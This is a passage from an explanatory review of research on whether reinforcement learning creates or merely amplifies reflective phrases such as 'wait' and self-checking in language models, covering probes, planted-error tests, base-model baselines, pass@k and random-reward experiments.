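Resampling has limitations too. If researchers remove a sentence that flags a mistake, the model may write an equivalent one on the next line, which makes an important sentence look unimportant. Resampling also takes a lot of compute for large models with long traces. And a sentence can affect the answer without doing what it describes. For example, a model might write "wait, I made a sign error" when the signs are fine, then recheck the calculation and find a different mistake. Resampling would correctly show that the sentence mattered, but not that the model had detected a sign error.

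People are not good at telling which steps matter by reading them, and neither are other methods that use only the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important steps looked with a measure of how important they were. The important steps could be identified from the text reasonably well in incorrect responses, but hardly at all in correct ones. This is likely because the decisive step in a wrong answer is often a visible mistake, while nothing comparable stands out in a correct answer. These results are compatible with those in *Thought Anchors*, because a step can matter a great deal without looking any different from the steps around it.

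### Reading the model's internal state

Testing the claim that "aha" marks no inner change requires different evidence, because altering the text doesn't reveal what was happening inside the model as it wrote. Researchers can look for an inner change with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, using only its activity up to a given point in the trace.

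Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. They interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and they showed the unfinished trace to a second language model and asked whether the first had settled on an answer. If the probe and the interrupted model both give the final answer long before the second model can find it in the text, the first model is still writing as though it were undecided, which they call performative reasoning.

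It was common on MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning matched the model's progress.

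A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. But other evidence suggested that the later text was often unnecessary. Ending R1's traces once the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's answer, preserved 97% of R1's performance on the general-knowledge questions and saved 68% of the tokens.

Boppana and colleagues then looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, which they call inflection points. In 215 of R1's 522 general-knowledge traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Inflection points made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. They were more than twice as common when R1's answer was less settled, as we would expect if the words were related to uncertainty.

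The abstract's claim that these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's internal belief is stronger than a twofold difference supports. The difference also doesn't show that a particular "wait" coincides with a particular shift, since harder questions could produce both more doubt and more reflective language across the whole trace.

Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points within ten steps of each shift. R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on the general-knowledge questions, but not on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, inflection points tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold, and the researchers concluded that there was no consistent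 pattern.

In some cases the timing does fit. In a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. After it wrote about the differences in Python 3, the probe switched to another option at about the same point as the text did.

This case shows what is wrong with the argument that a model has no inner state that "aha" could reflect. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that each new computation differs from the last by one token of input, but that is also true when the favoured answer changes. One added token can have a large effect on the model's internal activity, so experiments are needed to test whether "aha" tends to accompany such a change. Experiments so far have linked reflective language to uncertainty over a whole trace, but not reliably to the moment when the model changes its answer.

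### Planting an error

If "wait" is a response to mistakes, it should appear more often after a mistake than after correct work. Kou and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3 before and after zero-RL. For each problem, they prepared an unfinished solution with only correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both, and a program recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

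Before reinforcement learning, the word "wait" followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. Because both rates rose, the model may have become better at telling errors from correct steps, or it may just have become more likely to write "wait" overall.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can distinguish a lower threshold for reporting a signal from a better ability to detect it. A smoke alarm with a lower threshold catches more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. A better alarm catches more fires without a matching increase in false alarms.

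The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence for an error. The amount varies along a bell curve, and the curve is further to the right when there really is an error. The alarm goes off whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of errors that set off the alarm, and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

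- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F), the distance between the two curves
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them

A higher d′ means a better alarm, and a lower c means a readier one.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.07 | −0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.63 | −0.66 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

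For the first row, −0.07 − (−0.85) is about 0.77 (the table rounds the inputs), and −½(−0.07 − 0.85) is 0.46. For the second row, 0.63 + 0.66 is 1.29, and −½(0.63 − 0.66) is about 0.01.

The word became more accurate as an alarm, and it was also used more readily. If only the threshold had moved, d′ would have stayed at 0.77. With false alarms at 25.4%, z(H) would then be −0.66 + 0.77 = 0.11, a hit rate of about 54%. The actual rate was 73.7%, so more frequent use of the word explains only a small part of the rise in hits.

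Before running the test, Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, as words in human languages often lose meaning through frequent use. The test found the opposite, which is good evidence that "wait" hadn't become an empty verbal habit in this model, even though one solution used it 36 times.

The chance that a given "wait" marks an error also depends on how common errors are. Suppose one step in twenty contains an error. Before training, the chance of an error given a "wait" would be 0.05 × 0.471 / (0.05 × 0.471 + 0.95 × 0.199), or about 11%. After training, it would be about 13%. Most uses of the word would still follow correct work, because there is so much more of it.

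The improvement also comes from a single training run, and it may depend on how the run began. In two other OLMo-3 models, reinforcement learning started after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues tested these with a wider set of reflection markers, including "hmm" and "actually". Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger one. With the same markers, it rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in the zero-RL model. All the planted errors were in arithmetic, so we can't tell from this test whether the model also writes "wait" after a bad plan or a misread question.

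The test also doesn't record what the model does after the word appears. This matters because the models that solved rebuses often detected a conflict without making any useful revision.

Kou and colleagues tried to test the effect of the word "Wait" by inserting it after correct steps and comparing the results with those for a neutral "Next". They treated the result as inconclusive because neither their LLM judge nor the program meant to replace it proved reliable on these passages. According to the judge, the zero-RL model revised the step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the base model. If these figures were accurate, "Wait" could prompt a revision even when nothing was wrong. The zero-RL model does write "Wait" in response to planted errors, but it is still unclear whether writing it helps to correct them.

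## What base models do before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only have created a behaviour if the base model lacked it. Before concluding that reinforcement learning created a model's habit of checking its work, researchers therefore need to know whether the base model already does this on the same kind of problem.

It isn't always obvious whether a model "has" a behaviour. A student may never check homework, yet find the slip at once when a teacher says "look again". Similarly, a base model may have any of the following:

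- the word, if it writes "wait" or "recheck" unprompted, whatever comes next
- the behaviour, if it goes back unprompted and fixes a mistake
- the behaviour when prompted, if it fixes the mistake only after someone adds a cue
- an internal distinction, if its internal activity differs between places where a reasoning model would reconsider and places where it wouldn't, even though the base model seldom writes anything that shows this

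Some studies of base models appear to disagree only because they measured different items on this list.

### Reflection at step zero

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, found that some base models show signs of reflection before any reinforcement learning. They sampled 40,000 answers to 500 MATH problems from each model, at ten temperatures, and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", which people had confirmed as signs of reflection. They left out "wait" because they didn't trust it as a sign. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models used the phrases most. DeepSeek-Math and Microsoft's Rho-Math used them too, but Llama-3.1-8B never did. One Qwen base model also corrected itself on a question that another project had used to illustrate the aha moment in its own training.

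Much of this reflection did not help. A Qwen base model sometimes confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, but it also replaced right answers with wrong ones (in one case, it changed x = 12 to x = 4) or reflected repeatedly without reaching an answer. In a smaller Qwen model, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers. Liu and colleagues concluded that base models are prone to superficial reflection.

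The examples support that conclusion better than the count does. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the same group's follow-up, this smaller model solved only 33% of a similar set of problems with the same prompt. At that accuracy, about two-thirds of its reflective phrases would appear in wrong answers even if they were spread evenly and had no effect on whether the answer was right.

The follow-up also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, on 500 MATH problems using R1-Zero's prompt. The researchers reported "a decent amount" of reflection. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In a problem about a sum of fractions containing sines, it misread the pattern of the angles, wrote "Aha!", and went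 on to an identity with little bearing on the problem.

R1-Zero's base model already used reflective words, and at least once a useful correction followed them. A few printed examples can't show how often that happened. In DeepSeek's counts, "wait" was nearly absent early in training, which suggests that the base model rarely used it. The follow-up also found reflection more often in R1-Zero than in its base model, although reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

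### Correcting planted errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for error correction during pretraining. The researchers took correct worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, and had a program or another language model introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," and let the model being tested continue. They repeated this with 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on six sets of problems.

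In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. This is weak evidence, because one success was enough and the largest set had more than 9,000 items. The study also counted every right answer as reflection, so a model could pass by ignoring the flawed solution and starting again. The trend across checkpoints is more persuasive, because accuracy and the share of answers that explicitly identified an error both rose with pretraining compute. The average correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute was 0.76. After 198 billion tokens of pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued the cue with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

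To see what the cue contributed, Essential AI also tried no cue at all and the more pointed "Wait, I made a mistake". Let e be the share of cases in which the model, given only "Wait,", goes on to identify an error. The results fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," ≈ e × (accuracy with "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy from silent correction with no cue)

For example, if e is 40% and the two accuracies are 50% and 10%, accuracy with "Wait," is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The word helps to the extent that the model then identifies an error. During pretraining, e rose.

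Models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. The researchers tested this only on questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. In 154 of 240 combinations, the models corrected at least one of these answers. With more pretraining, they pointed out their own errors more often, but they improved much less consistently at correcting them.

In the main experiments, a researcher supplied both the flawed working and the word "Wait,". OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base model rarely writes the word on its own. Kou and colleagues counted 0.16 uses per thousand tokens. But before any reinforcement learning, the model had learned to respond usefully to the word by training on what Essential AI describes as organic web data. Reinforcement learning could still teach the model to write it unprompted.

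### A distinction the model rarely expresses

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that a small Qwen2.5 base model reflected in only about 0.6% of its answers to MATH problems. They then took traces from a version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, cut each one just before the word "wait", and had the base model continue. One trace, for example, stops after the fine-tuned model divides 3 by 0 while converting a point to polar coordinates. The base model reflected in 18.6% of its continuations.

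Part of the increase may come from style, because R1's chatty phrasing makes "wait" a likely next word even when nothing has gone wrong. Cutting equally chatty traces at points where no "wait" followed would help to separate the effect of style from the effect of mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity just before a "wait" with its activity at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed. The two sets of points formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, in both the fine-tuned model and the base model. The separation might reflect the presence of a problem, or just the sort of passage in which people write "wait", and a plot like this can't show which.

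In a further experiment, adding the average difference between the two sets to a model's activity made it reflect more, and subtracting it made it reflect less. More reflection raised accuracy on some tests by up to 12%. The base model therefore had some of the machinery for reflection but seldom used it. Because the fine-tuned model had learned by imitation, these results don't show whether reinforcement learning draws on the same machinery.

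### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues' *Inherited, Not Invented* gives the most direct evidence about the word "wait". They collected 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models which wrote the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. They counted a run as introducing the word if the trained model's rate passed that threshold and was clearly above the base model's. To avoid counting broken copies, they left out released models that scored less than half their published accuracy.

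Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs, but only one run introduced the word "wait". The table compares those runs with models that were trained differently.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
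| Further training of a base model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the most extreme case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B rose from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective openings did not replace "wait" in Kou and colleagues' own runs, where "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were practically absent.

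The gains in accuracy overstate how much reasoning improved, because some base models do badly only when the prompt is unfamiliar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0% in one of these runs. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that the same base model scored 69.0% on the same test when it was given only the question and its most likely answer was used. Much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

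A model can also reflect without writing "wait". Many of the 18 runs started from Qwen2.5 models, the family in which Liu and colleagues found the most reflective phrases, and those models wrote "recheck" and "try again" instead. Kou and colleagues' result is strong evidence that zero-RL seldom introduces the word "wait", but it doesn't show whether zero-RL introduces checking.

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The trained model also used the word under other sampling settings. Kou and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned the word but rarely used it, because a late stage of Qwen3's pretraining contained extra reasoning data. They can't confirm this, because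 it is unclear from Qwen's report whether that data included reasoning traces. A larger Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe used the word at a rate below the threshold.

OLMo-3, which had picked up the word "wait" in mid-training, wrote it up to 17.0 times per thousand tokens during zero-RL before the rate settled at about 12. The size of the increase depends on how researchers sample the answers. At a lower temperature, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens and the base model wrote it 5.1 times.

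Reinforcement learning can make a model use a word more or less often than the base model did, depending on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model as its developers, but with their own recipe, which had no penalty for diverging from a reference copy. After 400 steps, the word's rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the developers' run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step.

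### A word that reinforcement learning removed

These comparisons are observational, since models that differ in their use of "wait" also differ in training data and much else. Kou and colleagues therefore introduced the word themselves by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". This brought the word's rate to 7.52 per thousand tokens. They predicted that reinforcement learning would then make the word more common.

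After 400 steps, the model had stopped writing "wait". The word didn't appear once in about 3.1 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when answers could run to 8,192 tokens. This makes the original limit of 3,072 tokens a less likely explanation, although nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached that limit and so earned no reward, which would discourage any wordy habit.

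When the planted word was a neutral "Next,", its use fell by 88%, so training was removing much of the planted style and not just "wait". One possible reason is that GRPO suppresses phrases that go with wrong answers. "Wait," could easily be such a phrase in a small model that has learned to write it without learning to do anything useful next. That explanation is a conjecture, but the experiment does show that a word the model uses before reinforcement learning won't necessarily survive it.

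Kou and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. Three of their six main predictions failed, one test was inconclusive, and they didn't run the other two. The zero-RL runs they examined used models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics in English. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and we can't assume that reinforcement learning would be equally unlikely to introduce new phrases in a model that large. They also measured the use of a word, which may or may not introduce reflection.

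### Base models that learned from reasoning models

Fewer and fewer base models have learned only from people's writing. MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, like OLMo-3, learned from reasoning data before any reinforcement learning, and both write "wait" more than four times per thousand tokens. All four of the newer Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested also write it.

A habit that a base model shows before reinforcement learning may still have come from reinforcement learning in another model. If developers publish reasoning traces from a model that gained a habit this way, and another company trains a base model on them, the second model can show the habit before any reinforcement learning of its own. To find out where a habit originally came from, researchers have to look at models whose training data predate such traces.

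That makes DeepSeek-V3-Base especially important. In the supplement to their Nature paper, Guo and colleagues write that its pretraining data came only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added. But they report that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from these indirectly. They also write that the model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and that this enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve.

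The model in *DeepSeek-R1* had already absorbed many human ways of reasoning in pretraining. This weakens the paper's reason for skipping human examples, which was to avoid confining the model to those ways of reasoning.

In January 2025, journalists reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model would have learned from whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check how much AI-generated text it contained.

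The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's data were probably ordinary step-by-step solutions from earlier models, not long reasoning traces full of "wait". DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, with its raw traces hidden. The phrase "\*awkward silence\*" sounds more like someone joking on an internet forum. If the reflective phrases came from people's writing, that would explain why they sound human even if the model does not reason like a person.

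### What the baseline rules out

R1-Zero's base model already used the words "aha" and "wait" before reinforcement learning, and the Pascal's triangle example suggests that some useful self-correction was also present by then. DeepSeek's claim that reflection arose spontaneously during reinforcement learning is therefore too strong.

Training may still have made reflection more frequent, better timed or more effective. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection. In OLMo-3, "wait" was already common before zero-RL, but after training it more reliably indicated a planted error. A base model that needs someone to write "Wait," before it finds its mistake also lacks the tendency to look for mistakes unprompted.

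It is harder to show that a base model lacks a behaviour than that it has one. If researchers sample n independent answers and never see the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.6% for 500 answers. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers would have a 0.5% chance of appearing in a test of 500. In a training run of that size, it would appear about 53 times even if training never made it more common. Training would reinforce it each time it led to a right answer where other answers failed.

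In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that if the right answer is among a base model's fifteen or so most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. Training could do the same for a reasoning strategy that the base model rarely uses.

A claim that a base model lacks a behaviour should state how many answers the researchers sampled. General-Reasoner's base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. A sample a tenth of that size would probably have contained no instances, and reinforcement learning would then have appeared to introduce the word.

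## Whether reinforcement learning amplified or created the behaviour

After reinforcement learning, General-Reasoner wrote "wait" more than a hundred times as often per token as its base model. One researcher could reasonably say that training produced the habit, and another that the base model already had it and training only made it more common. They would agree on the counts but mean different things by "produced". The claim that reinforcement learning produced humanlike strategies has the same ambiguity, and experiments that seem to conflict often test different meanings of it.

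### Four senses of "produced"

Suppose a trained model squares both sides of an equation, solves it, and then substitutes the roots back into the original equation. Training could have led to this check in four ways.

| What training did | The base model beforehand | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified the check | Sometimes substitutes back | The base model does it unprompted at a measurable rate, and the rate rises everywhere, even on 3x + 5 = 11 |
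| Taught the model when to check | Can substitute back, but does so at the wrong times or only when prompted | The base model checks well if someone supplies the cue at the right moment. After training, checks become more common after squaring but not after reversible steps |
| Combined known steps | Can solve an equation, and can test whether a number satisfies one, but doesn't do both in sequence | Each step appears alone in the base model's answers, but the sequence never does, even with a cue. The trained model uses it, including on kinds of equation missing from its training |
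| Gave the model a new step | Can't test whether a number satisfies an equation | The test is missing from a large sample of the base model's answers, with or without a cue, and the trained model performs it |

Combining is a form of acquisition, since the sequence is new, but it asks much less of the training than inventing a step would.

Reinforcement learning can produce a solution that the base model would in practice never have written, even if every update only amplifies something the model already does. GRPO learns only from answers that the model itself writes, so no single update can reward something the model never does. Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning can only amplify, but this holds for one update, not for a whole run. Suppose a solution needs ten choices, and the base model makes each correctly 10% of the time. It would get all ten right about once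 in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the choices separately and raises the success rate on each to 90%, the model gets all ten right 35% of the time.

### Why one model improved and another didn't

Gandhi and colleagues tested how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

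Before reinforcement learning, Qwen verified, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards far more often than Llama. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour and repeated the reinforcement learning.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles using backtracking alone, backtracking with one of three other behaviours, or all four. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of one of these types, a step they call priming. When Llama was primed with examples that included backtracking, it improved during reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, or more.

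The controls rule out some simpler explanations. When the examples had an empty reasoning trace, or one padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, Llama finished at only 30–35%, so being allowed to write longer answers wasn't enough. Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours after training on these examples. When every example showed the right behaviours but reached a wrong answer, Llama did as well as it had with correct examples, so the examples didn't need to contain correct solutions.

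Countdown examples might teach tricks specific to the puzzle, so the researchers also tried general mathematics. They had a larger Qwen model find web documents that contained the four behaviours and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning. A control set of the same size, with few of the behaviours, helped little. However, only for the first set was the rewriting model instructed to make sure the behaviours appeared, so Llama was partly imitating another model's reasoning.

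These experiments are good evidence that, in small models on this puzzle, having the behaviours beforehand makes reinforcement learning work better. They don't show that the behaviours are necessary, because a model that rarely backtracks might just need more than 250 training steps.

The priming experiments show reinforcement learning amplifying and suppressing behaviours under controlled conditions, but they reveal less about what it produces. In Llama models primed with all four behaviours, training made backtracking and verification more common and backward chaining and subgoal setting less common. But backward chaining and subgoal setting each survived when the priming examples had paired it with backtracking alone, so whether a behaviour lasted depended on what else the model could do. Nobody tested whether the model had also become better at choosing when to backtrack. Qwen's later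 habit of trying combinations without commenting on them is even harder to classify, because it could be the earlier checking with the words left out or a switch to plain enumeration.

Imitation can also improve reasoning on its own. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long Countdown traces without reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH problems and from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME. Weaker models trained on the same kind of traces mostly copied the traces' length. A capable model could therefore learn a general habit of backtracking and checking entirely from examples, so a study that primes a model with examples before reinforcement learning has to measure the two effects separately.

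### One success in 256 attempts

Many researchers have approached the question by asking which problems a model can solve at all. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
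| 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% |

If training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 60%, the model goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable for a user, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, hardly changes. A base model that matches its trained version over many attempts could therefore already solve the same problems, but less often.

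Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across several model families and types of task in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, and that imitating a stronger model can give them new ones.

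Guessing could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one trace with sound reasoning. Five of six such AIME problems did too, leaving out an ambiguous case. Some of the base model's successful AIME traces were long and reflective. These checks make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the result.

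Their further claim, that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model, relies on weaker evidence. It uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more predictable answers. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the ten crucial ones a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if all 1,000 had a probability of 0.9, yet the chance that the base model would make all ten crucial choices is one in 10³⁰.

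Pass@k also measures how many problems a model solves, not which strategies it uses. If training led a model to solve quadratics by factoring instead of trying whole numbers until one fits, its pass@256 could stay the same. Qwen's switch from spoken to silent checking on Countdown is a real change in strategy that pass@k can't detect. Pass@k can also rise without any new strategy, for example because a model has learned to state its answer in the format the checker accepts.

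A rise in pass@256 does not prove that the model has acquired anything new. If reinforcement learning amplifies a rare success, raising the success rate per sample from 0.01% to 2%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 99.4%. To find out what happened to a strategy, researchers have to identify it in large samples of traces from the models before and after reinforcement learning, and compare how often and where it occurs.

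### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's probable answers more probable, some other way of doing so should work as well. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by raising the base model's probability for each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer three times as probable as another became 81 times as probable. Because there are too many possible answers to list, their program approximates the result. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version largely according to how probable each version is under the base model. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

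The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% |

Power sampling, which favours more probable answers, recovered most of the gain without a reward or training. It did slightly better than the trained model on programming problems, which the GRPO run hadn't covered. However, answers averaged only 600 to 679 tokens under all the methods for which Karan and Du give lengths. This GRPO run had not produced the long, reflective traces that started the debate, so the result is evidence about accuracy but very little evidence about where those traces came from.

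Karan and Du's result with power sampling also hasn't carried over to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tried power sampling on the base model. On MATH, power sampling recovered 17.7% of the gain from training. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues measured gains from a base model already sampled at a reduced temperature. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. It also handled long answers badly there, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A better sampler might recover more, but so far sharpening alone doesn't explain what training added on hard problems.

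### Rewards from a coin toss

Another way to test for amplification is to use rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that accuracy on MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that the model used code, which it couldn't run, to work through problems in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards, even with uninformative rewards. These rewards could not have taught the model that code helps, so training must have amplified an existing habit for some other reason.

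With random rewards, good and bad answers both have an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out. One explanation for why they don't is that training limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability. If the limit allows a relative rise of a fifth, a token at 1% can reach it by rising to 1.2%, but a token at 90% never can, because it would need a probability of 108%. The limit therefore restricts rare choices more than common ones, and common behaviours can become more frequent. If the model's most common behaviours happen to be good ones, accuracy rises too.

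A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unreliable results, and inverted rewards caused performance to collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such training activates memorised shortcuts. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen. It attributes the effects of random rewards to the update limit and to changes in how varied the model's output is.

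Even the prompt can affect the outcome of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, although there was no problem to solve.

The explanations remain in dispute, and the gains were small or absent in Llama and OLMo-2 and largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Whichever explanation is right, if reflection becomes more common in a Qwen model during reinforcement learning, that doesn't show that reflection earned rewards unless the rise is larger than it would have been with random rewards.

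### Learning when

A base model may be able to backtrack or check its work but lack a sense of when to do it. In Kou and colleagues' tests with planted errors, OLMo-3's "wait" became a more accurate signal of an error after zero-RL, which suggests that training can improve this sense. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the same distinction between ability and timing by building a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, signals from a reasoning model determined which kind of reasoning step was due, and the researchers prompted that step by adjusting the base model's internal activity. For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered roughly 76% of their performance gain over the base model. The result was very different for models fine-tuned on traces, and Venhoff and colleagues concluded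 that the two kinds of training teach different things.

The hybrid shows that the base model can do much of the reasoning if something else directs it. It's less clear that the directions contain only information about timing, since a signal that triggers a check at exactly the right place may also reflect some knowledge of what has gone wrong.

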